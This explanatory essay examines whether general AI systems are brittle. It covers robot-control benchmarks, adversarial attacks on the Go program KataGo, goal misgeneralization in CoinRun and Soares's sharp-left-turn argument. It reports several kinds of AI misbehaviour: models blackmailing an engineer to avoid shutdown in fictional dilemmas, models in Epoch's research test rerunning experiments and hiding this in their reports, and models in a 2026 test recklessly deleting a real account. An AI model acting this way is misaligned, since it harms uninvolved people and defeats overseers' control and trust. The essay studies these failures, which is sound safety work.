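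A small calculation supports the reply. A rule that turns the answers to 60 yes-or-no questions into one yes or no has to cover 2⁶⁰ cases, about a billion billion. Most such rules have no pattern, so knowing one means storing every case, which is far more than any brain can hold. But nobody needs to know a rule without a pattern. People could be unable to learn almost every possible task and still learn nearly every task they care about, so the dispute leaves open how much worse breadth makes an agent at useful tasks.

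### Weak steps in the argument

Carlsen would lose to a computer that examines millions of positions a second even if he had only ever learned chess, so his defeats do not show that breadth makes an agent worse at a task.

The ecological evidence is also weaker than the paper implies. The paper cites the 1988 and 2012 reviews described earlier, both of which doubted that trade-offs were common enough to explain specialization in general. The argument from finite energy has a gap too. Dividing energy among infinitely many tasks leaves none for any of them, but developers want a system that can do a long, finite list of tasks, many of which overlap.

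The best possible specialist of a given size is by definition at least as good at its task as any generalist of that size, because a developer could use a copy of the generalist for that one task. But the specialists that developers actually train may be much worse than the best possible one. For example, a model trained only on legal contracts may read them less well than a model that also learned from novels and textbooks, because contracts alone contain too few examples of how language works.

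Goldfeder and colleagues also make an exception for systems that "internally" recover specialization. Some large models send each piece of text through only a few of their many internal subnetworks, and the paper counts this as specialization. A general model that matched the best protein specialist might then support their view instead of refuting it. Calling such a model specialized may be a reasonable description of how it works, but its owner would still have one system that does both the protein work and the general work.

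Their proposal also depends on broad learning. They recommend that systems first acquire generic knowledge from large amounts of unlabelled data, because this makes later specialization faster. So they accept that broad training is useful, and claim only that one trained system is unlikely to be the best at everything.

### When breadth costs little

Covering more tasks takes little extra capacity when the tasks share much of what they require. Suppose a specialist needs 60 units of capacity for shared knowledge, such as grammar and arithmetic, and 40 for knowledge useful only for its own task. The table uses these invented numbers to compare ways of covering ten tasks.

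| System | Shared knowledge | Knowledge specific to each task | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Generalist of the same size | 60 | 4 | 100 |
| Larger generalist | 60 | 40 | 460 |
| Ten separate specialists | 60 in each | 40 | 1,000 |

At equal size, the generalist holds only a tenth as much information about each task as the specialist does. But a generalist 4.6 times as large can match all ten specialists with less than half their combined capacity of 1,000 units. It would need all 1,000 if the tasks shared nothing, and tasks like folding proteins and folding laundry share very little.

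A specialist with 460 units might still do better at its one task, if there is that much more worth knowing about the task. But often no one has a reason to build such a specialist, because its users would have to pay for all of it, while a general model's developer can spread the cost over everyone who uses the model. In practice, generalists can therefore be much larger than the specialists they compete with.

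Studies differ on how much performance a model loses on each task when it is trained more broadly. Adding artwork to the training data of the image model described earlier barely reduced its accuracy on photographs. The Llama models usually got worse elsewhere after reinforcement learning in only one environment, but the Qwen models that trained on five environments did well in all of them. The evidence that Goldfeder and colleagues cite for negative transfer is a 2017 survey. It predates the first GPT model, so it can't show how large the effect is in today's models.

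A general model can also specialize on demand. Instructions and a few examples in its input may be enough. In *test-time training*, the model's parameters also change as it works on a single problem. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system of this kind, TTT-Discover, that rewrote a small program used by AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system. AlphaFold is the main example of a successful specialist in the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. The new program improved on the best human version by more than 15%. Expert engineers thought its strategy resembled the best human solutions but was "executed better".

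A developer can specialize one copy of a model, use it and delete it, while the original keeps all its other abilities. An organism that adapts to a new niche can't keep a copy of its old self. The generalist model's disadvantage is then the time and computing power it needs to specialize, which is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. Models are improving on this measure. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game.

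### Language models as robot controllers

Robot control is a good test because companies have built models specifically for it. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines the results of many robot tests into one ranking. In November 2026, the general language models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Both usually control robots by writing code. Their ranking contradicts the claim that a generalist must lose to existing specialists, although a better specialist may be possible.

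The general models' breadth can have other disadvantages. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model succeeded one time in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115. A specialist that is cheaper but slower, or faster but less accurate, could be more useful in a factory. *Robot-Use Agents* also warns that language models may be less reliable than established robotic systems where safety is critical.

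Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test had ten tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano, moving a chess piece to give checkmate and watering plants. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

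GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time with the piano, the abacus and a task that involved fitting a part onto a moving cart. All the models walked the robot to its goal every time. But across 90 attempts they got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

A language model that can add numbers on an abacus with robot hands can use its abilities well outside text. But Artificial Analysis compared language models with each other, not with a controller built for this robot, so the test doesn't show whether a generalist does worse than a specialist.

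General-purpose models may soon be able to handle cloth. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports a test in which a real two-armed robot tried 16 tasks 30 times each. The average success rate was 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% two months later with GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

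How people connect a model to a robot can matter as much as the model. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra picked the right object 90% of the time when it controlled the robot from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When GPT-6 Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it scored 25% on an easier version of the test. Anthropic found that earlier language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for the robot. A general model that directs a specialist controller is the kind of modular system that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

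### Less brittle, or at home in more places?

When models succeed at controlling robots, it could be because broad training has made them better at coping with new conditions. It could also be because developers have added robots to the training, which makes robots part of the home environment.

Playground found that, across 21 language models, those that scored higher on coding tests usually also ranked higher at controlling robots, which suggests that a general skill carries over. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the newest leading models control robots much better than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the trend, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of beating a rival. Its odds are therefore about nine times what its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's are about three times. Gemini 4 Carbon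 stayed close to the trend. It is much better at coding than the previous Gemini model but gained only 70 points at controlling robots.

Playground believes that developers trained the leading models specifically for robots. If so, much of the recent progress came from enlarging the models' home environment. The public results can't confirm this. Robot-specific training is harder to use as an explanation for the older models' trend, however, because that trend links robot control to a different skill.

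The distinction may not matter to a user if the home environment covers everything an agent will face, because the agent then won't fail because of unfamiliar conditions. It matters when nobody knows what the agent will face, and the best evidence for such cases comes from tasks that are new to everyone.

### New answers and new kinds of task

A task can be new because nobody knows the answer or because the agent has never done anything like it. The model GPT-5.6 Sol has produced very different results on these two kinds of task.

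In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a mathematical problem open since the 1970s. The conjecture concerns networks of points and lines that stay connected if any one line is removed. It states that every such network has a set of loops that together use each line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces use each edge twice. No proof existed before, so the model could not have memorized one.

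LeCun has long argued that models of this type are brittle over long tasks. If each step has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1%, a model would complete 5,000 steps without a mistake less than 1% of the time. This assumes that errors occur independently and that the model never corrects one. A model that checks its work can do better than this, and GPT-5.6 Sol's solution to an open problem suggests that it can do so at least sometimes.

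But mathematics is familiar work for a language model, which learns from a great many proofs. The same model did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need on their first try. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on a partly secret set of games and 13.33% on the public set.

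Much of this apparently severe brittleness came from the way people ran the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that one setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning and the other let it condense a long history. Zeng and colleagues went further by having the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.35% on the public games with no change to its parameters, so it already had the ability that the original setup had not brought out.

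Newer models still depend on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, which allow a model to keep notes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup. People designed these setups knowing what kind of test the model would face, so they did part of the adapting themselves.

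### Inventing a training method

AI research involves both kinds of novelty, because nobody knows the answer in advance and the path to it is unclear. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. In the human method, called SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen it. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips and no internet access.

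On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. After adjusting for its much slower training and excluding gains from repeated runs, the figure was 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their reports hid or played this down.

The models seem to have failed because the idea was hard to make work, rather than because the task was unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the text in a separate run, but all three still fell short of the original result.

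SDPO is also a demanding standard, because Epoch AI chose a published success and most research projects achieve less. The experiment shows that these models could not match a good piece of human research on demand, but it does not show that a typical researcher would have done better with the same budget.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. A proof is either valid or not, but the value of a research project depends on which question it asks, how its experiments are designed and how honestly it is reported. In their first test results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes this as early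 evidence from two case studies.

The way developers train models gives a reason to expect them to do better on tasks whose results are easy to check. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a program can score a proof or a piece of code far more easily than an expert can judge a research plan. Checkable tasks therefore make up more of the home environment. A model can also use a checker while it works, trying many approaches and keeping the one that passes, which is impossible if nobody can quickly say what counts as success.

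It is less clear that the gap is growing. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the organization's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over. The tasks were different, so the two results don't show a precise trend, but they suggest that AI is getting better at open-ended work too. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the standard for Epoch's employees.

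To find out whether the gap is widening, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks and compare progress on these with progress on checkable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as models improve.

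## Can an opponent always find a situation in which a strong agent fails?

Most of the tests so far measured how agents do on average in conditions that nobody chose in order to defeat them. An opponent can look for the worst conditions instead. Suppose an agent may face any situation *x* in a set *X*, each with probability *p*(*x*), and earns a score *S*(*x*) between 0 and 1. Its average performance *A* and worst-case performance *W* are

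*A* = Σ *p*(*x*) *S*(*x*) and *W* = min *S*(*x*),

where both the sum and the minimum cover every *x* in *X*. In these terms, an adversarial failure is an unacceptably low *S*(*x*) that an opponent finds by searching *X*. The probabilities don't appear in the formula for *W*, so even an agent that keeps a high average as ordinary conditions change may have a terrible worst case.

Some agents give an opponent no way to win, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly. For games in general, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses *exploitability*, the average amount each player could gain by switching to the best reply while the others keep their strategies. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, and both choose rock 40% of the time and the other two options 30% each. Either could switch to playing only paper, winning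 40% of games and losing 30%, so exploitability is 0.1 per game. It falls to zero if both choose each option a third of the time.

A single loss doesn't prove that an agent is exploitable. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a superhuman program, Obscuro, that very occasionally loses in two moves. A beginner who plays the right two moves can therefore beat it sometimes, but not reliably. In games with chance or hidden information, *S* has to be the agent's average result against a given strategy.

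### A champion that loses to a weak player

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than any human.

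Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started with random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but could not see the network's parameters. It played early, weak versions first, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

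The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. But a new adversary trained against the patched program found a weakness that is much harder to fix. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until just before it loses the ring.

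This *cyclic* attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a collection of game records. His colleague Kellin Pelrine, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and copied its strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also beat the program after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone.

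If KataGo's home environment is the games it plays against itself, it therefore has a large home drop. It also loses to a rival, because a novice does better against the same opponent. It is less clear whether training caused a net loss. The finished adversary also beat a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training, but did poorly against a much earlier one. That earlier version had a different weakness, which an early form of the adversary exploited. Later versions of KataGo mostly did not share this weakness, so training seems to have replaced some weaknesses with others.

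### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, this training had enabled KataGo to win 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without any search (*Adversarial policies in Go*). But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

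Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had trained for longer, and also tested two other defences. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained this program from scratch through self-play, and it reached the level of top human players. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

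| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

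The 91% came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks in the table were all cyclic. The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network isn't the cause of the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never have to learn to judge a large ring.

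The defences did make attacks harder. An adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. In another test, an adversary that won 65% at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

A different network design may still help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and trained the combined network on games between strong human players. On 24 games from the original cyclic adversary, the attack's success rate was 23.91% against this network, compared with 70.44% against a conventional network trained on the same human games. The combined network also played better overall. But nobody trained a new adversary against it in this test, and KataGo had also looked safe before researchers trained an adversary against it.

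### What the Go experiments leave open

The experiments show that an agent can be far better than any human on average and still have a flaw that an opponent can find and exploit repeatedly. Such a flaw should have been easier to avoid in Go, since KataGo trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to win. The experiments don't show that every strong agent has such a flaw, or how easily an opponent could find one in other circumstances.

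Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this flaw before their attack. Training their adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a single specialized chip, 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It also required a frozen copy of KataGo to practise on, which someone facing an unfamiliar or hostile system might not have.

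Once someone has found a flaw, though, others can exploit it much more easily. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never practised against. Those rates are low, but a player as weak as the adversary should win almost none. Pelrine used the attack himself and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. An opponent may therefore be able to practise on a public system and use what it learns against a private one.

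In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, apparently without using such an attack. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the head start at about 17 points and reports that KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game plus extra time. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). So the best human needed a head start to win by normal means, while Pelrine, using the cyclic attack, could give an older program a head start and still win.

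The experiments also don't show what would happen if the agent could learn from its losses during the contest. KataGo stayed frozen while its opponents practised, so it kept repeating the same mistake. A human player who lost this way would probably become suspicious after a few games. In the nine-round defence, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. This suggests that an agent that kept learning could often fix a weakness faster than an opponent could find the next one. But it would still lose some games first, which matters much more when a single failure is a disaster.

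Finding flaws with less computation could help both attackers and defenders, since defenders can train agents on the failures they find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't require training a new opponent to search for situations in which a game-playing agent fails. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training agents against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods made agents in a two-player game somewhat harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat all of them more than half the time.

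### Do larger models have fewer flaws?

Making KataGo stronger by increasing its search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million visits, only reduced its loss rate from 97.3% to 72%. More search worked much better against some later attacks, after KataGo had trained on similar ones. Search may be most useful when the network can already roughly recognize the danger and the details remain to be worked out.

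The studies reviewed in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger image models, and those trained on more unlabelled images, tend to be more resistant to attack. But two groups that measured how this resistance grows with computing power concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. For language models, the paper cites evidence that larger models resist one type of attack somewhat better, and that models reliably become more resistant when they compute for longer before answering.

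These results depend on how hard the attacker tries, since many attacks succeed more often with more computing. If a larger model resists an attack that breaks a smaller one, the attack may only need more computing. The important comparison is between the extra effort for the attacker and the extra effort for the defender. By this standard, KataGo's defences helped, because Wang and colleagues needed more computing for each percentage point of wins against the versions that had practised on cyclic positions. They think that with much more practice of this kind, exploiting KataGo could take too much computing to be practical, though nobody has shown that it would.

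### Strange intelligence or missing understanding

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a powerful system can fail at something easy and still be very capable. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments in which it works. Any way of combining performance across these into a single score would be arbitrary because there are so many possible goals and environments. AI systems also work very differently from human brains, so their strengths and weaknesses should form an unfamiliar pattern, which they call *strange intelligence*.

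If intelligence has many dimensions, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle shows only that an image model has a blind spot. On a single scale of intelligence, that mistake alone would rank the model below anyone who would never make it. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that humans lack general intelligence. For the same reason, a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

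The opposing view is that these errors show the models never learned the concepts that determine the right answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, which compared image classifiers to a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply with a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and others, which found that classifiers fooled by altered images were responding consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. But real features can still be shortcuts that stop working when conditions change.

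The Go experiments test the two views, and they are good evidence that KataGo lacks a general concept of when a ring of stones is safe. After KataGo trained on examples of the cyclic attack, new versions still worked, using rings of slightly different shapes or with different stones inside them. If it had the concept and had merely misevaluated a few rings, the training should have fixed the problem. To a person these attacks are the same trick, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

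Such a failure is poor evidence that KataGo understands little about Go, since a program with only a superficial grasp of the game could hardly beat professionals so consistently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that an agent can lack one concept and still have outstanding ability. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws the stronger conclusion in its title because strong human players can beat the best programs. Whether that follows depends on if "superhuman" means better than people against normal opponents or against every opponent.

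Their comparison with optical illusions is less convincing, because people who know about an illusion can check it with a ruler. KataGo's closest equivalent is to search further, which often failed to prevent the error. The argument also covers only isolated errors. If a system failed on a broad sample of tasks chosen in advance, calling its intelligence strange would not be a reason to dismiss the failures. Even with a single blind spot, the harm depends on who chooses the tasks. KataGo's is almost harmless to someone analysing ordinary games, but it can make the program lose nearly every game against an opponent who knows about it.

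## Do an agent's abilities and its aims carry over together?

KataGo lost its rings of stones because it lacked a skill. An agent can also fail by keeping its skills and using them to pursue a goal nobody intended. This is goal misgeneralization, illustrated in the first section with an imaginary weather reporter. The best-known real case comes from CoinRun, the platform game with generated levels.

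### The coin and the wall

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels. An agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to a random reachable place in each level. The agents still dodged the hazards and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

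This is hard to measure because an agent running past will touch some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A crude program that moved only right, up and right, or down and right, in random order, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's extra 3.6 points may just reflect its skill at staying alive. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

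Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent ran into the real coin more often than that, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin.

They also made the wall passable to test whether the agent's aim was to reach the wall or simply to go right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the agent had learned two different substitutes for the coin.

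In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

A little variety in training largely solved the CoinRun problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and their agent then handled coins placed anywhere. Both remedies require someone to notice beforehand that training needs to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

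Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the aim afterward. Their system compared images from the new levels with what had earned reward in training, and produced two guesses about the goal. After a person picked the right one, the agent trained further and got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The method needed access to the new environment before the test, but no new rewards.

### Failing outright and succeeding at the wrong thing

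An agent that wanders aimlessly and one that runs confidently to the wrong place may get the same score. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling them apart by asking which better explains the agent's path: an agent pursuing some goal, or a fixed rule with no goal. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from a goal-pursuing agent is

*P*(agent | path) = *p*(path | agent) / [*p*(path | agent) + *p*(path | rule)].

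They tested the method on invented paths across a small grid. Paths that led directly to the goal's old location scored above 99.9%, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route scored about 7%. The method separates the two failures here, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Both failures count as brittleness because the agent scores much lower outside its home environment, but they differ in whether the agent keeps its abilities. A warehouse robot that freezes in an unfamiliar building is a nuisance. A robot that navigates the building perfectly, but carries every box to where the loading dock used to be, could leave the entire stock in the street. Better navigation would fix the first problem but make the second worse. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence causes only accidents, whereas a capable agent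 can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

### Soares's claim

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that a very advanced AI's capabilities will by default generalize further than its alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend. He expects some system eventually to become highly skilled in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, far outside its home environment and without specific training for its greatest feats. He calls this change a "sharp left turn" and expects the system's good behaviour to break down at the same time.

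His main reason is that feedback from the world corrects errors of ability more consistently than errors of aim. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many kinds of task, just as one can learn the same arithmetic by counting apples or sheep. Broad training therefore tends to make a system generally competent, but nothing comparable pushes it toward the developers' goal.

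CoinRun has the same asymmetry on a small scale. An agent that misjudges a jump lands in lava and loses its reward, so training corrects the jump. But training doesn't correct an agent that aims for the right-hand side instead of the coin, because the coin is there too and the agent still gets its reward. If that agent explored the new levels without rewards, it could learn how everything in them works, but not that the coin is the goal.

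Soares adds that competence can undermine training directly. A system can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running, so one that reasons well has a reason to resist being switched off, whatever habits its developers taught it.

He illustrates the argument with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an individual's genes, but our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and they could not have understood the genetic reasons. People now understand those reasons but haven't made spreading their genes a goal, and they invented contraception. Human abilities have grown enormously, but hunger and sexual pleasure still motivate people as they did our ancestors.

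Soares accepts that his view is hard to test in time. He expects systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, so good results now would not reassure him. That does not make him wrong, but readers have to judge his argument mostly by its reasoning and the analogy.

### Is evolution a good comparison?

Critics of the analogy say that human ability jumped for a reason AI development does not share. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes more than a billion adjustments in 20 years, while natural selection makes roughly one per generation. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation learned. If one part in 10,000 survived, and both kinds of adjustment were worth about the same, knowledge would have built up some 100,000 times faster than genetic change. The critics argue that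 AI developers have no similar untapped source of improvement, because they already put most of their computing power into the model's own learning.

They also dispute the part about motives, because the brain of a person born today learns from scratch in modern conditions. Comparing ancient humans with modern ones is therefore a comparison between agents trained in different places, not a test of one agent facing a distribution shift.

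These objections greatly weaken evolution as evidence, especially for a *sudden* change, but they weaken the rest of Soares's argument less. The CoinRun agent did train in one environment and act in another, and its skill carried over but its aim did not.

Some optimists argue that alignment should generalize *further* than capabilities. It is usually easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Someone can want a sick friend to recover without knowing any medicine, and the wish still applies when a new drug appears. Language models also learn much about what people value before reward training, so developers can build on concepts the model already has, whereas evolution could work only through crude signals such as hunger. The argument is weakest in moving from knowing what people want to wanting it too, because a model can describe human values perfectly and be motivated by something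 else.

The answer may depend on how independently a system learns. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years and nobody supplied humanity with better training, yet people got from stone tools to nuclear weapons by producing ideas, keeping those that worked and building on them. AI models have mostly improved because developers trained new versions, which lets developers check and correct each version's behaviour. A system that kept learning on its own would repeatedly face options that its alignment training had never covered, without anyone checking in between. Public models did very little such open-ended learning in early 2025, so their good behaviour was weak evidence about systems that do a lot of it.

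### Training that carried over

Researchers can already test whether aims taught in one setting hold in another. Anthropic found that, in fictional dilemmas, models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to a gap in training. Claude 4 could act by using software tools, but nearly all the training meant to make it behave well consisted of conversations without tools, so its aims had a narrower home environment than its abilities.

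They compared several ways to fix this, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
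| More refusals with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The model in the last row was trained only to give thoughtful advice in conversation, not to resist temptation itself, yet its own behaviour improved when it was using tools. The last two rows have equally good scores, but the model trained on advice did best overall in separate audits covering other situations. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, so it had made the problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

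The reasons given in the examples mattered more than the actions shown. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Even adding descriptions of irrelevant tools to ordinary conversations helped, much as moving the coin in a few levels had helped in CoinRun.

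These results are evidence that aims can carry over, but they come from older models and fictional tests, and giving advice about an ethical dilemma has a lot in common with facing one. Such success is also not typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tried many variations to find methods that worked, and several did not.

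### When the exercise was real

Real accidents in 2026 tested agents' abilities and aims. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached another company's systems during testing. Anthropic reported three incidents in July and later found a fourth. They involved seven runs and four models: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model.

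Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computer. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected to the real internet. Their skills worked on real systems too. Mythos 5 got into a security company's live database, and Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target.

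Anthropic first explained that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. That explanation alone would place the fault in their understanding rather than their aims. But in September it published a fuller assessment, which concluded that some of the models had discounted good evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. To test this, investigators showed fresh copies of the same models pieces of evidence from the incidents, one at a time.

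| Model | Evidence judged real by fresh copies | Evidence judged real during the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Research model | 66% | 31% |

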